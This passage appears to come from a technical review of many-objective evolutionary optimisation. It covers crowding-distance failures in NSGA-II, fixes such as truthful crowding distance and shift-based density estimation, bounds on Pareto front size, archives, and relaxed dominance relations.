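A single resistant solution can also distort comparisons among good ones. Many algorithms rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 over the current non-dominated set. Liu and colleagues give an example with two minimized objectives, in which five good solutions range from (0.8, 0.2) to (0, 1) and a resistant one sits at (100, 0). Rescaling shrinks the difference between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) on the first objective from 0.6 to 0.006, while the difference on the second stays at 0.6. The first objective then has almost no influence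 on the choice between them. The resistant solution becomes (1, 0), which appears as close to the ideal as (0, 1).

### Test problems with resistant regions

Ikeda and colleagues left open whether dominance-resistant solutions occur in real problems and do serious harm there. Zheng and colleagues list several applications with weak Pareto boundaries, including the multi-objective travelling salesman problem and automatic map generation. The structure is therefore more than a curiosity, but a list of cases doesn't establish how common it is or how much harm it does.

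To make the effect visible, Fieldsend (2016), in *Enabling Dominance Resistance in Visualisable Distance-Based Many-Objective Problems*, constructed problems with three, four and eight objectives in which every solution is a point in a square. Each objective has its own set of marked points, and a solution's score on that objective is its distance to the nearest one, where smaller is better. In one three-objective problem, marked points for all three objectives sit close together in two places, and the triangles they form are Pareto optimal. Elsewhere in the square, Fieldsend placed pairs of marked points for two of the objectives, without one for the third.

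A solution halfway between one such pair scores 0.0375 on two objectives and 0.38 on the third. Only two points in the square dominate it, one in each triangle. Both match it on those two objectives but score 0.065 on the third.

On this problem, NSGA-II's population had closed in on the Pareto-optimal triangles after 10,000 evaluations, but after 100,000 it consisted almost entirely of resistant solutions. IBEA, an algorithm that compares solutions by how much one would have to improve to match another on every objective, was less affected, though it often lost one of the two triangles. Fieldsend suspects that NSGA-II got worse because crowding distance made it discard the closely packed Pareto-optimal solutions first and keep the more widely spaced resistant ones.

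## When rewarding spread drives the search away from the front

When all solutions tie on dominance, NSGA-II uses crowding distance to keep the most isolated ones, and with many objectives most of the empty space is far from the front. On DTLZ2 with m objectives, the space at distance g from the front grows in proportion to (1 + g)^(m−1). At 0.83, the average distance of random solutions, there is about 3 times as much space as on the front with three objectives, and nearly 800 times as much with twelve.

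In *Shift-Based Density Estimation for Pareto-Based Algorithms in Many-Objective Optimization*, Li, Yang and Liu give an example with four minimized objectives. Solution A scores (0, 1, 1, 100), B scores (1, 0, 2, 1), C scores (2, 1, 0, 1) and D scores (1, 2, 1, 0). None dominates another. A is slightly better on the first objective and far worse on the fourth, but a tie-breaker that rewards distance from the nearest neighbour ranks it first, because its nearest neighbour is about 99 away, while B, C and D each have one within 3. A can then push a better solution out of the population.

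### NSGA-II with and without crowding distance

Purshouse and Fleming measured the effect by comparing their two versions of NSGA-II. D2 breaks ties by crowding distance, and D1 breaks them at random. They ran both on DTLZ2 with three, six and twelve objectives, using 100 solutions and 1,000 generations. The best amount of random variation might change with the number of objectives, so they tested every combination of 12 probabilities of altering a variable and 12 typical sizes of alteration. They did this for each version and number of objectives, once with mutation alone and once with recombination alone, for a total of 1,728 runs.

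They required a good run to reduce the population's median distance to the front by more than 0.5 from its starting value and to end with the population's extent within 25% of the front's.

With three objectives, both versions got close to the front over a wide range of mutation settings. With twelve, the range of settings that worked well for D1 was only slightly smaller than with six, but D2's had kept shrinking substantially. Where mutations were frequent and large, D2 finished its thousand generations considerably further from the front than a random sample of 100 solutions would be. D1 did not move away from the front in this way at any setting.

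Recombination made the divergence worse. With six objectives, D2 already ended far from the front when recombination altered every variable by a moderate amount, while D1 still did well at the same setting. Earlier studies of DTLZ2 had altered each variable with probability 0.5, which works well for D2 with three objectives, but with twelve D2 ends far from the front at that setting.

A high share of non-dominated solutions can't fully explain this, because the share rose rapidly to 100% in D2's population with three objectives as well as with twelve, and D2 works well with three. Dominance resistance also contributes. If most children were dominated, the search would stall, but with twelve objectives many children neither dominate their parents nor are dominated by them, and selection by crowding distance then favors the most remote ones.

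Recombination then reinforces the drift, because it changes a variable only slightly when the parents have similar values for it and more when their values differ. Once selection has concentrated the population around poor values of the distance variables, children stay near those values, but they continue to spread sideways because the position variables remain varied. At very low rates of variation the drift disappears, because most children are exact copies of a parent. Copies have a crowding distance of zero, so D2 chooses at random, as D1 does.

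Removing crowding distance isn't a good remedy, however. D1 often collapsed onto a small part of the front, and with three objectives, D2 achieved both closeness and spread under a much wider range of recombination settings than D1 did. With twelve objectives, each version achieved both under very few settings. Li and colleagues also ran NSGA-II with and without crowding distance on DTLZ2 with ten objectives. The standard version gradually moved away from the front, while the version without crowding distance came much closer to it. However, their plot measures only closeness, which is where D1 is strong.

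To see whether a larger population helps, Purshouse and Fleming repeated the six-objective runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 solutions. Larger populations improved spread. They hardly changed closeness to the front in the runs with mutation but improved it in the runs with recombination, which Purshouse and Fleming attribute to the greater variety among the parents. Even in large populations, the usual recombination settings performed very poorly with many objectives.

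The experiment covered only one test problem, and each setting had a single run, so any one result could be luck, although neighbouring settings mostly behaved alike. But an earlier comparison by Khare, Yao and Deb fits the explanation. Purshouse and Fleming report that in that comparison, with many objectives, NSGA-II and another algorithm, SPEA2, produced well-spread solutions far from the front, while a third, PESA, got close to the front but covered it poorly.

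### Losing solutions that are already optimal

Crowding distance can also fail when every solution is already on the front. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, studied the OneMinMax problem, in which every solution is a Pareto-optimal string of bits. For an even number of objectives m, the string is divided into m/2 equal blocks, and the number of zeros and the number of ones in each block are separate objectives, both maximized. The only task is to collect one string for every point on the front.

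On the OneMinMax benchmark with two objectives, NSGA-II quickly finds the whole Pareto front if its population is at least four times the size of the front. Zheng and Doerr proved that it doesn't with three or more objectives, no matter what fixed multiple of the front's size the population is. With overwhelming probability, the population misses a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations exponential in the front's size, however the algorithm creates its children.

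The reason is that crowding distance looks at each objective separately. With two objectives this does no harm, because the two rankings are opposites and a solution has the same two neighbours on both. With more objectives, its neighbours on one objective may be far away on the others. Zheng and Doerr give an example with 400 bits and four objectives:

- (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200)
- (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99)
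- (100, 100, 100, 100)

The first four solutions form two pairs of near-duplicates, and the last is far from all of them. Dropping one member of a pair would lose almost no diversity. But the last solution has neighbours just 1 above and 1 below it on every objective, so its crowding distance is only 4 × 2/101, or 0.08. Each of the others scores at least 3.9, so NSGA-II would drop the isolated solution first.

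The proof uses a simpler property of crowding distance, which is that only a limited number of solutions can have a positive one. Each objective counts bits in a block of length 2n/m, so it has at most 2n/m + 1 different values. When the algorithm sorts the solutions on that objective, those with equal values form a run, and only the two at the ends have a neighbour with a different value. At most two solutions per value therefore gain crowding distance from that objective. Over all m objectives, at most 2 × m × (2n/m + 1) = 4n + 2m solutions have a positive crowding distance, while the front has (2n/m + 1)^(m/2) points. Here are both figures for strings of 40 bits.

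| m | Values per objective | Most solutions with positive crowding distance | Points on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 164 | 41 |
| 4 | 21 | 168 | 441 |
| 8 | 11 | 176 | 14,641 |
| 10 | 9 | 180 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 9,765,625 |

With two objectives, positive crowding distances can protect every point on the front, but with ten they protect at most 180 of 59,049. All the other solutions tie at zero, and NSGA-II chooses among them at random. Because selection removes half of the merged pool of parents and children, a front point with two copies in a large pool loses both with a probability of about one in four. The search finds new points but keeps losing old ones. Removing solutions one at a time and recalculating the distances doesn't help, since removing a solution with zero distance leaves the other distances unchanged.

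For three objectives, Zheng and Doerr count the zeros in the whole string and the ones in each half. The limit is then 4n + 6 solutions, or 166 for a 40-bit string, while the front has 441 points.

OneMinMax is unusual because every solution is optimal. In *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024) proved a similar result for a problem where most solutions are not optimal. Each block has two objectives, the number of 1s before the first 0 and the number of 0s after the last 1. A string is Pareto optimal only if every block consists of 1s followed by 0s. The front has the same size as before, and the limit of 4n + 2m still applies, because each objective again has at most 2n/m + 1 values. Their claim that the limit holds for any problem whose objectives take at most n + 1 values is too broad. With n + 1 values per objective,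 the same count gives 2m(n + 1), or 328 instead of 168 for 40 bits and four objectives.

In this problem, copies accumulate too quickly for dominance to protect the optimal solutions until the search has found them all, although in principle it could. With 40 bits and a 1/40 chance of flipping each one, a child is identical to its parent 36% of the time. With four objectives, the chance that it is a different Pareto-optimal string is at most 10%. Copies of known optimal solutions therefore overfill the first front while part of the Pareto front is still missing, and crowding distance then decides which solutions survive.

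These proofs give little indication of how much of the front NSGA-II would miss in practice. In the LeadingOnes proof, the fraction guaranteed to be missed is below one in a million, so it matters only for enormous fronts. Evidence for a larger gap comes from experiments. With 40 bits and four objectives, Doerr and colleagues ran NSGA-II with populations two, four and eight times the number of points on the front. It found part of the front quickly and then struggled to cover the rest, though larger populations covered more. Adding recombination made no real difference. Mutation that always flips exactly one bit, and so never produces a copy, covered much more of the front but still not all of it. The proof doesn't apply to that kind of mutation, and Doerr and colleagues have no explanation for the improvement.

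The two failures need different repairs. Purshouse and Fleming's runs drifted towards poor solutions because NSGA-II rewarded those solutions for being isolated. The failure on OneMinMax occurs because crowding distance measures isolation badly.

### Measuring isolation across all objectives

Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, proposed a "truthful" crowding distance. It still sorts the solutions from best to worst on each objective, but a solution's score on that objective is now its distance, measured across all objectives, to the closest solution above it in the list. The top solution scores infinity, and each solution's scores are added up as before.

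The isolated solution in the five-point example now scores 8 instead of 0.08. Two of the others are at the top of at least one list and score infinity. The remaining two score about 4 to 6, unless a tie puts them at the top of a list too. Selection would therefore usually remove one of the near-duplicates first.

The new measure gives a positive distance to exactly one copy of each distinct vector of scores and zero to the other copies. If the population has room for the largest possible set of mutually non-dominated vectors, selection removes only surplus copies, and the search never loses a front point it has found. Zheng and colleagues proved that NSGA-II with this measure covers the whole front of OneMinMax, the LeadingOnes problem and two other problems in a number of generations polynomial in n. Similar guarantees hold for NSGA-III, which replaces crowding distance with reference directions,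 and SMS-EMOA, which replaces it with hypervolume.

The guarantee is less helpful when there are many objectives, because the population must be at least as large as the front. On OneMinMax with 40 bits and ten objectives, each generation would need 59,049 evaluations. Calculating the distances also takes time proportional to the square of the number of solutions, but so does NSGA-II's dominance sorting. The guarantee does not protect a smaller population from drift, since the truthful distance still rewards a poor solution for being far from the others.

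SPEA2 already measures isolation across all objectives. When it has too many non-dominated solutions, it removes the one closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by distance to the second nearest neighbour, then the third, and so on. It recalculates after each removal. In the five-point example, the isolated solution is 141 away from its nearest neighbour and the others are less than 3 away from theirs, so SPEA2 removes one of the near-duplicates.

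Doerr, Krejca and Stanković (2025) showed in *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* that this rule distributes places evenly among the distinct non-dominated vectors, for any number of objectives. With 882 places for 441 vectors, each vector keeps at least two copies, or its only copy if it has just one. They used this to derive faster running times on problems with two objectives. On OneMinMax, SPEA2's population can be somewhat larger than the front without increasing the total number of evaluations by more than a constant factor, while NSGA-II's evaluations grow in proportion to its population. They credit Ren and colleagues with earlier guarantees for any number of objectives.

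SPEA2 has a different weakness when it has too few non-dominated solutions and must fill the remaining places with dominated ones. It then ranks equally dominated solutions by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour alone, where k is about the square root of the number of solutions in the pool. Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2026), in *SPEA2+*, analysed this rule on a two-objective problem with two Pareto-optimal strings, all ones and all zeros. Once the search has found all ones, a promising string with many zeros may produce several similar children. The parent and children form a cluster in which every member has a close k-th neighbour, so selection can remove them all at once.

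For any fixed population size, SPEA2 therefore takes exponential expected time to find both optima. SPEA2+ compares the distances to all neighbours and removes dominated solutions one at a time. It needs only on the order of n log n evaluations, provided it also rejects duplicate strings. In experiments with 80 bits and up to 25 parents, SPEA2 found both optima within 512,000 evaluations in under 10% of runs, while SPEA2+, NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA always did. This failure doesn't depend on having many objectives, and it probably matters less when there are many, because few solutions in the population are then dominated.

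### Making poor solutions look crowded

Khare, Yao and Deb's comparison showed that SPEA2's even treatment of non-dominated vectors doesn't prevent drift. The tie-breaker has to take some account of quality. Li and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to prevent drift. Wagner and colleagues gave the solutions at the ends of each objective a crowding distance of zero instead of infinity, which brought NSGA-II clearly closer to the front but risked losing diversity. Adra and Fleming switched the reward for spread on and off by comparing the population's extent with that of the front, which requires knowing roughly where the front ends.

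Li and colleagues' own method, shift-based density estimation, changes the positions of the other solutions before measuring how crowded a solution is. To assess a solution p, it moves every other solution q to p's value on each objective where q is better, and leaves q's other values unchanged. Only the objectives on which q is worse than p then contribute to the distance between them, so p looks isolated only if every other solution is much worse than it on at least one objective.

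In the four-solution example, B is far better than A on the fourth objective, so B's value there moves from 1 to 100. Its value on the second objective moves from 0 to 1. The shifted B is (1, 1, 2, 100), which is only 1.4 away from A instead of 99. C and D end up 2 and 1.4 away from A. Measured from B, A is still about 99 away because it is that much worse on the fourth objective. All four solutions now have a nearest neighbour at a distance of 1.4, and SPEA2's tie-breaking rule would remove A first.

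The method adds no parameters and very little computation, and it works with any measure of crowding. Li and colleagues added it to NSGA-II, SPEA2 and PESA-II, and report that it improved all three on many-objective problems. They found one of the resulting algorithms competitive with five others at balancing closeness to the front with spread. Unlike the truthful crowding distance, the method has no proof that the search will keep the front points it finds.

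The method can also penalize solutions that should be kept. On the sharply curved front that Wang and colleagues constructed, the end point (0, 1) is Pareto optimal and lies 0.94 from the middle point (0.0625, 0.0625). When the method assesses the end point, it moves the middle point to (0.0625, 1), which is only 0.0625 away, so it treats the end point as crowded, just as it did A.

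## What it costs to represent a whole front

An algorithm that ranked solutions well and spread them evenly would still have to return enough of them to show the available trade-offs. The number depends on the dimension of the front, how finely the solutions must cover it, and how much of it the user wants to see.

### Dimension and the number of points

Suppose the robot's operator maximizes all m objectives. Two Pareto-optimal policies can't have the same scores on m − 1 objectives and different scores on the last, because the one with the higher last score would dominate the other. The front therefore contains at most one vector for each combination of the first m − 1 scores. With speed and pedestrian clearance, each speed has at most one best clearance, so the front is a curve. Adding crossing safety makes the front a surface, because each pair of speed and clearance has at most one best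 crossing score. In general, the front has the full m − 1 dimensions if the operator can trade each of the other objectives against the last one independently.

If each objective is divided into ten levels, the same argument limits a set of mutually non-dominated vectors to 10^(m−1) members. Bazgan, Jamain and Vanderpooten (2013), in *On the number of non-dominated points of a multicriteria optimization problem*, proved the general bound of c^(m−1) for c levels and calculated the exact maximum. With the levels numbered from 0 to 9, as in the table, the largest set consists of all the vectors whose levels add up to half the highest possible total, rounded down if necessary. Their totals are equal, so none of them dominates another.

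| m | 10^(m−1) | Largest possible non-dominated set | Set if the levels must add up to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 55 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 715 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 432 million | 48,620 |

The last column describes a flat front on which all objectives share a total of nine steps. Its counts grow much more slowly, so the shape of the front matters as well as its dimension. But the grid is also much coarser than it looks, because nine steps can't cover ten objectives, and every vector therefore leaves at least one objective at zero. The same calculation gives the number of evenly spaced weight vectors that a method needs if it searches along fixed directions.

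As objectives are added, a population of fixed size covers the front more thinly. If the front has one dimension fewer than the number of objectives, 100 solutions allow ten levels per dimension with three objectives, about three with five, and fewer than two with ten. In experiments on ten-bit NK-landscapes, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the distance between the score vectors of two randomly chosen Pareto-optimal solutions grew almost linearly with the number of objectives. The bit strings also grew less alike. With more than 13 objectives, two Pareto-optimal strings differed as much as two random ones, so recombining them probably preserves little of what made either good.

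### Worst cases and typical cases

Combinatorial problems, in which a solution is a selection of discrete items, can reach the exact maximum. Bazgan and colleagues give a family of route-finding problems with an even number m of objectives to minimize. Each route passes through a chain of stages, and each stage offers one link for every way of adding 1 to half of the objectives and 0 to the rest. The objective values of every complete route therefore add up to the same total, so no route dominates another.

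Their bound is far below the number of solutions when the scores are coarse. In their example, any two of a network's 101 points can be linked, and each link has three costs, all whole numbers from 0 to 10. The task is to connect all the points with 100 links at the lowest total costs. There are about 10^198 ways to connect the points, but each of the three totals is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so their formula allows at most 751,501 mutually non-dominated cost vectors.

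Finer scores can make the front enormous even with only two objectives. In *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, Röglin (2020) gives the example of a knapsack problem that maximizes profit and minimizes weight, where item i has profit and weight both equal to 2^i. A heavier selection is always more profitable by the same amount, so every selection is Pareto optimal. With 50 items, there are about 10^15 selections.

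Röglin notes that in applications the number of Pareto-optimal solutions usually grows only moderately with the size of the problem. He attributes this to the worst cases depending on exact coincidences between the numbers. Suppose an adversary chooses the profits of n items freely, but for each weight can choose only an interval of length 1/φ between 0 and 1, from which the weight is drawn at random. The expected number of Pareto-optimal selections is then at most n²φ + 1. For 50 items and intervals of length 0.01, this bound is 250,001.

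The proof cuts the range of possible total weights, from 0 to n, into very thin slices. The probability that a slice contains a Pareto-optimal selection is at most nφ times its width. Adding these bounds over all the slices gives n²φ, and the extra 1 is for the empty knapsack.

This result is much less reassuring when there are many objectives. Bökler, Ehrgott and colleagues (2016), in *Output-sensitive Complexity of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization*, cite a bound by Brunsch and Röglin proportional to n^(2m)φ^m. It is polynomial in n for any fixed m, but with 50 items and ten objectives, n^(2m) alone is about 10^34, far more than the 10^15 possible selections. Actual fronts may be much smaller than this bound. Stanojević, Vujošević and Stanojević (2013), in *On the cardinality of the nondominated set of multi-objective combinatorial optimization problems*, proved polynomial growth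 for problems with whole-number coefficients, under assumptions they consider reasonable for most practical problems. Still, Bökler and colleagues limit their claim that fronts are usually manageable in practice to small numbers of objectives.

### Approximate Pareto sets

An operator may not need every Pareto-optimal policy if nearly equivalent ones are available. An ε-approximate Pareto set contains, for every feasible solution, one that is worse by at most a factor of 1 + ε on each objective. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved that such a set always exists and that, for a fixed number of objectives m, its size is polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the problem's description, though exponential in m.

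Their proof assumes that every objective is positive and lies between 2^(−p) and 2^p, where p is polynomial in the length of the description. It goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of each objective into levels whose upper end is 1 + ε times their lower end. This takes about 2p·ln 2/ln(1 + ε) levels, or roughly 1.4p/ε when ε is small.
2. The levels of all m objectives together divide objective space into about (1.4p/ε)^m boxes.
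3. Keep one Pareto-optimal solution from every box that contains any.

Every Pareto-optimal solution shares a box with a kept solution, so the two differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε on each objective. Any other solution is dominated by a Pareto-optimal one, so the kept solutions cover it too.

The exponent falls to m − 1 if we divide only the first m − 1 objectives into levels and keep the solution in each box that is best on the last objective. That solution is within the factor of every other solution in its box on the first m − 1 objectives, and at least as good on the last. Here are the resulting upper limits if the robot's scores run from 1 to 10, with higher scores better.

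| ε | Levels per objective | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 625 | 390,625 | 3.8 trillion |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 10 million |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 262,144 |

Increasing ε helps most when there are many objectives, but it may make the approximation too crude to be useful. With ε = 1, the only representative of a policy that scores 7 on all ten objectives could be one that scores 4 on nine of them.

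With two objectives, even a small ε can greatly reduce the number of solutions needed to represent the front. In Röglin's knapsack example, the profits of the non-empty selections span a factor of about 2^50. Dividing that range into levels 10% wide gives 364 levels, so 365 selections, including the empty one, can represent all 10^15. Bökler and colleagues point out that in some of these pathological two-objective examples, the whole front lies on a single line, so it is simple to describe despite its huge number of points.

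The guarantee also depends on how the operator states each objective. Suppose one policy completes 99.9% of road crossings without incident and another completes 99%. Their incident rates differ by a factor of ten, but their success rates differ by a factor of only 1.009. If the objective is stated as a success rate, a set with ε = 0.01 might therefore include the second policy and leave out the first.

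Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that an algorithm can construct a small approximating set in time polynomial in the description length and 1/ε exactly when it can solve a simpler problem in such time. Given a target for every objective, it must either find a solution that meets all the targets or establish that no solution exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + ε. Solving this problem at every corner of the grid produces the set. For a fixed number of objectives, such algorithms exist for shortest paths and spanning trees. None exists for cutting a network in two while minimizing two separate measures of the cut, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

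### Smaller fronts and partial coverage

These counts are upper limits for completely covering a front with m − 1 dimensions. A degenerate front has fewer dimensions. Suppose the robot has ten objectives, speed and nine safety scores, and beyond a certain point the safety scores can be improved only by driving more slowly. If slowing down improves all nine at once, the front is a curve. With ten levels per objective, each of the ten objectives can change level at most nine times along the curve, so the curve passes through at most 91 boxes. The largest possible set on the same grid has 432 million vectors. An operator who doesn't know that the front is a curve has to detect this from the scores, which is a separate problem.

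Even if the front has all nine dimensions, the operator may have no use for most of it. A policy in the bottom half of the range on any safety score may be unacceptable, however fast it is. Requiring a score in the top half of the range on every objective leaves five levels per objective and reduces the limit from a billion solutions to about 2 million. That is still too many to inspect, so some methods search for a small set of solutions instead of covering the region at a fixed spacing.

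### Keeping an archive

To keep every trade-off it finds, a search stores them in an archive of all the solutions that no other solution found so far dominates. It must compare each new solution with this archive. If the archive is a plain list of N solutions with m scores each, this can take up to m·N comparisons of individual scores. Tree structures can save time by ruling out whole groups of solutions at once. For one of them, ND-Tree, the average time grows like m·N^b, where b is the probability that a check has to follow more than one branch. With 60,000 solutions, N^b is about 245 for b = 0.5 but 60,000 for b = 1, when the tree's time grows as fast as a list's.

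Allmendinger and colleagues measured the time needed to maintain an archive of nondominated solutions on 16-bit NK-landscapes with 3 to 20 maximized objectives, using 30 landscapes for each number of objectives. They fed all 65,536 solutions into the archive in random order and compared a plain list with ND-Tree, Quad Tree and MFront II. The total time grew exponentially with the number of objectives for all four structures. The list was fastest with three or four objectives, because the archive was short and a new solution was soon compared with one that dominated it. Quad Tree was fastest with 12 to 17 objectives, and ND-Tree was fastest with 5 to 11 and 18 to 20.

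Much of the growth in total time came from the growth of the archive. The time per Pareto-optimal solution changed only slightly for the two trees. A further test of whether the structures still saved work measured how the time per new solution increased as the archive filled up. With few objectives, this time was almost constant or grew more slowly than the archive. It became roughly proportional to archive size between four and six objectives for Quad Tree, between five and seven for the list and MFront II, and between six and eight for ND-Tree. With 20 objectives, it was proportional for all four.

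They attribute the change to the weakness of dominance with many objectives, since every structure relies on dominance to skip comparisons. They conclude that from about eight objectives, the computation needed to update an unlimited archive will grow exponentially whichever method is used. The trees could still be several times faster than a list, because proportional growth does not determine the constant factor. The exact thresholds may also differ for other problems. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that speed may depend strongly on the data and on the order in which solutions arrive, and they cite work by Fieldsend in which the results also varied considerably between computers.

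### Choosing from thousands of policies

Once the front has been computed and stored, the operator still has to choose one policy. Ishibuchi and colleagues estimate that approximating a whole many-objective front may take thousands of solutions, and Purshouse and Fleming warn that so much information may overwhelm the operator. Spending ten seconds on each of the 6,000 vectors in the five-objective example would take almost 17 hours.

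Plots become less useful as the number of objectives grows. A scatter plot can show two or three objectives, and plotting every pair of m objectives takes m(m − 1)/2 plots, or 45 for ten objectives. Even together, these plots don't show which policies are non-dominated. Among 100 random policies with ten independent objectives, about 94 are non-dominated, but only about five appear non-dominated on any one plot. A policy that looks poor on every plot may still be the best compromise across all ten objectives.

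Other displays keep all the scores visible. A parallel coordinate plot has one vertical axis per objective and shows each policy as a line across them, while a heatmap shows each policy as a row of coloured cells. Both can show ten objectives, but thousands of overlapping lines or thin rows are hard to compare by eye.

Asking the operator for preferences scales much better than representing the whole front. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the number of weights or target levels grows only in proportion to m. Methods that ask for a judgement on every pair of objectives, such as the analytic hierarchy process, need 45 judgements for ten objectives, whereas the front on the ten-level grid can contain up to 432 million vectors. But an operator may not know how much speed to give up for crossing safety before seeing the available trade-offs. Navigation methods therefore let the operator explore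 the trade-offs and adjust those preferences interactively.

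## Relaxed dominance relations

An operator who can't state exact preferences may still be able to rule out some trade-offs. In the four-policy example, few people would choose D over C to gain one point on crossing safety, but Pareto dominance can't remove D. A relaxed dominance relation can, because it lets each solution dominate a larger region of objective space, which leaves fewer pairs incomparable. Le and Landa-Silva, in *Obtaining Better Non-Dominated Sets Using Volume Dominance*, trace the idea to work by Yu in 1974.

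The examples below use the same four policies. Their scores for speed, clearance and crossing safety are A (9, 3, 4), B (6, 7, 5), C (5, 6, 8) and D (4, 2, 9), and higher is better.

### Exchange rates between objectives

Ikeda and colleagues proposed α-domination to remove dominance-resistant solutions. The operator sets only a lower limit on what a gain on one objective is worth in terms of another. They compare this to exchanging currencies. The exact rate may be hard to assess, but one dollar is usually worth at least 0.1 euro, and one euro at least 0.1 dollar.

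Let α_ij be the least amount of objective i that a unit of objective j is worth. For minimized objectives, define

g_i(x, y) = f_i(x) − f_i(y) + Σ α_ij · (f_j(x) − f_j(y)), summed over every j except i.

Solution x α-dominates y if g_i(x, y) ≤ 0 for every i and g_i(x, y) < 0 for at least one i. If the objectives are maximized, the inequalities are reversed. When all the trade-off rates are zero, α-dominance is the same as Pareto dominance.

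C is one point worse than D on crossing safety but five points better in total on the other two objectives, so C α-dominates D if every rate is 0.2. α-domination removes only D at that rate. At 0.6, it leaves only C, and at 1, it ranks the policies by total score.

α-domination is equivalent to Pareto dominance on blended objectives. If F_i = f_i + Σ α_ij f_j, then g_i(x, y) = F_i(x) − F_i(y). The relation is therefore transitive: if x α-dominates y and y α-dominates z, then x α-dominates z. Ikeda and colleagues also prove that any solution that nothing α-dominates is Pareto optimal, so the relation can lose part of the true Pareto set but can't add anything to it.

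In the three-objective example, which minimizes x², (x − 20)² and y², α-domination blends the objectives so that all three include some y². A dominating solution then no longer needs exactly the same x, because a large enough reduction in y can make up for a small change in x. At a rate of 1/9, (12, 6) α-dominates (8, 40). It is 80 worse on the first objective, but its total improvement of 1,644 on the other two counts for 183 on the first. At 1/100, the same improvement counts for only 16, so (12, 6) no longer α-dominates (8, 40). Even at this lower rate, the solutions that α-dominate (8, 40) cover about 0.9% of the square, whereas those that Pareto-dominate it cover none of its area.

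However, α-domination also removes the ends of the Pareto set. If every rate equals c, the first blended objective is lowest at x = 20c/(1 + c) and the second at x = 20/(1 + c). Only the Pareto-optimal solutions between these two values remain.

| Rate | Part of the Pareto set that remains | Share of its length |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | x from 5 to 15 | 50% |
| 1/9 | x from 2 to 18 | 80% |
| 1/100 | x from 0.2 to 19.8 | 98% |

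Ikeda and colleagues reran their dominance-based algorithm with each of these rates. At 1/3, the population came closest to the front but did not cover its ends. At 1/100, it covered nearly the whole front, but more of its solutions remained far from it.

### Tolerances and dominance areas

ε-dominance, which Laumanns and colleagues introduced, ignores any loss up to a fixed tolerance. In the additive version that Wang and colleagues use, x ε-dominates y if f_i(x) − ε_i ≤ f_i(y) for every minimized objective, with strict inequality for at least one. The multiplicative version ignores differences of up to a factor of 1 + ε, the tolerance that defines an ε-approximate Pareto set.

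ε-dominance accepts a small loss without requiring a large gain in return. With a tolerance of one point, C ε-dominates D, but it also ε-dominates B, even though B is one point better than C on both speed and clearance. α-domination at a rate of 0.2 keeps B, because C's three-point gain at crossings is too small to offset the two losses.

Le and Landa-Silva point out that a solution can ε-dominate one that Pareto-dominates it. With a tolerance of one point, a policy that scores 6.2 on every objective ε-dominates one that scores 7 on every objective, which in turn ε-dominates one that scores 7.8. But the first doesn't ε-dominate the last, so the relation isn't transitive. A search that replaced solutions by this rule could get worse one small step at a time. *An Angle Dominance Criterion for Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the algorithm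 ε-MOEA divides objective space into boxes and keeps at most one solution in each. The algorithm can then compare the boxes by Pareto dominance, which is transitive.

Sato, Aguirre and Tanaka (2007), in *Controlling Dominance Area of Solutions in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, use a parameter S to expand or contract the region that each solution dominates. For minimized objectives with no negative values, Liu and colleagues give the formula as

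f′_i = r · sin(ω_i + Sπ)/sin(Sπ),

where r is the length of the vector of objective values and ω_i is its angle to the axis of objective i. The algorithm then applies Pareto dominance to the new values f′_i. Expanding the sine gives a form that is easier to interpret:

f′_i = f_i + cot(Sπ) · √(Σ f_j²), summed over every j except i.

At S = 0.5, the cotangent is zero and the objectives don't change. A lower S expands the dominance area. A higher S contracts it, so a solution may fail to dominate one that is worse on every objective.

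With two objectives, this is α-domination with an exchange rate of cot(Sπ), which is 0.16 for S = 0.45. With more objectives, the square root makes the exchange rate depend on a solution's position. *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Based on Adversarial Decomposition* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) mentions a later relation, generalized Pareto-optimality, that expands the dominance area in the same way for every solution.

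Choosing S is difficult. On knapsack problems, Sato and colleagues found that the best setting depended strongly on the number of objectives, the size of the search space and how hard it was to satisfy the constraints. Liu and colleagues set S to 0.49 for five objectives and 0.30 for twenty on DTLZ2, which raises the cotangent from 0.03 to 0.73, but they used 0.49 for both on WFG2. They also adjusted the tolerance of ε-MOEA for each problem. On DTLZ1, they used 0.059 with five objectives and 0.485 with twenty.

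### Counting objectives

Farina and Amato argue in *A fuzzy definition of 'optimality' for many-criteria optimization problems* (2004) that Pareto dominance is often a poor model of human decisions when there are many criteria. One of their alternatives counts objectives. Let n_b be the number of objectives on which p is better than q, and n_e the number on which they tie. As Liu and colleagues state the rule, p dominates q if the two differ somewhere and

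n_b ≥ (m − n_e)/(k + 1), with k between 0 and 1.

At k = 0, p must be better on every objective where the two solutions differ, which is Pareto dominance. With ten objectives and no ties, k = 0.25 requires p to be better on at least eight.

Counting doesn't depend on the units of the objectives, but it ignores the size of each difference. B is one point better than C on both speed and clearance and three points worse at crossings, so it wins the count two to one. If the objectives are speed, clearance and care of parcels, a policy that scores (7.1, 7.1, 0) beats one that scores (7, 7, 9). A counting rule can therefore favour the solutions that α-domination was meant to remove.

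In Farina and Amato's fuzzy version, a small difference on an objective can count partly as a win and partly as a tie. That would greatly weaken the two narrow wins in the parcel example. But someone must decide what counts as small on each objective, so the units matter again.

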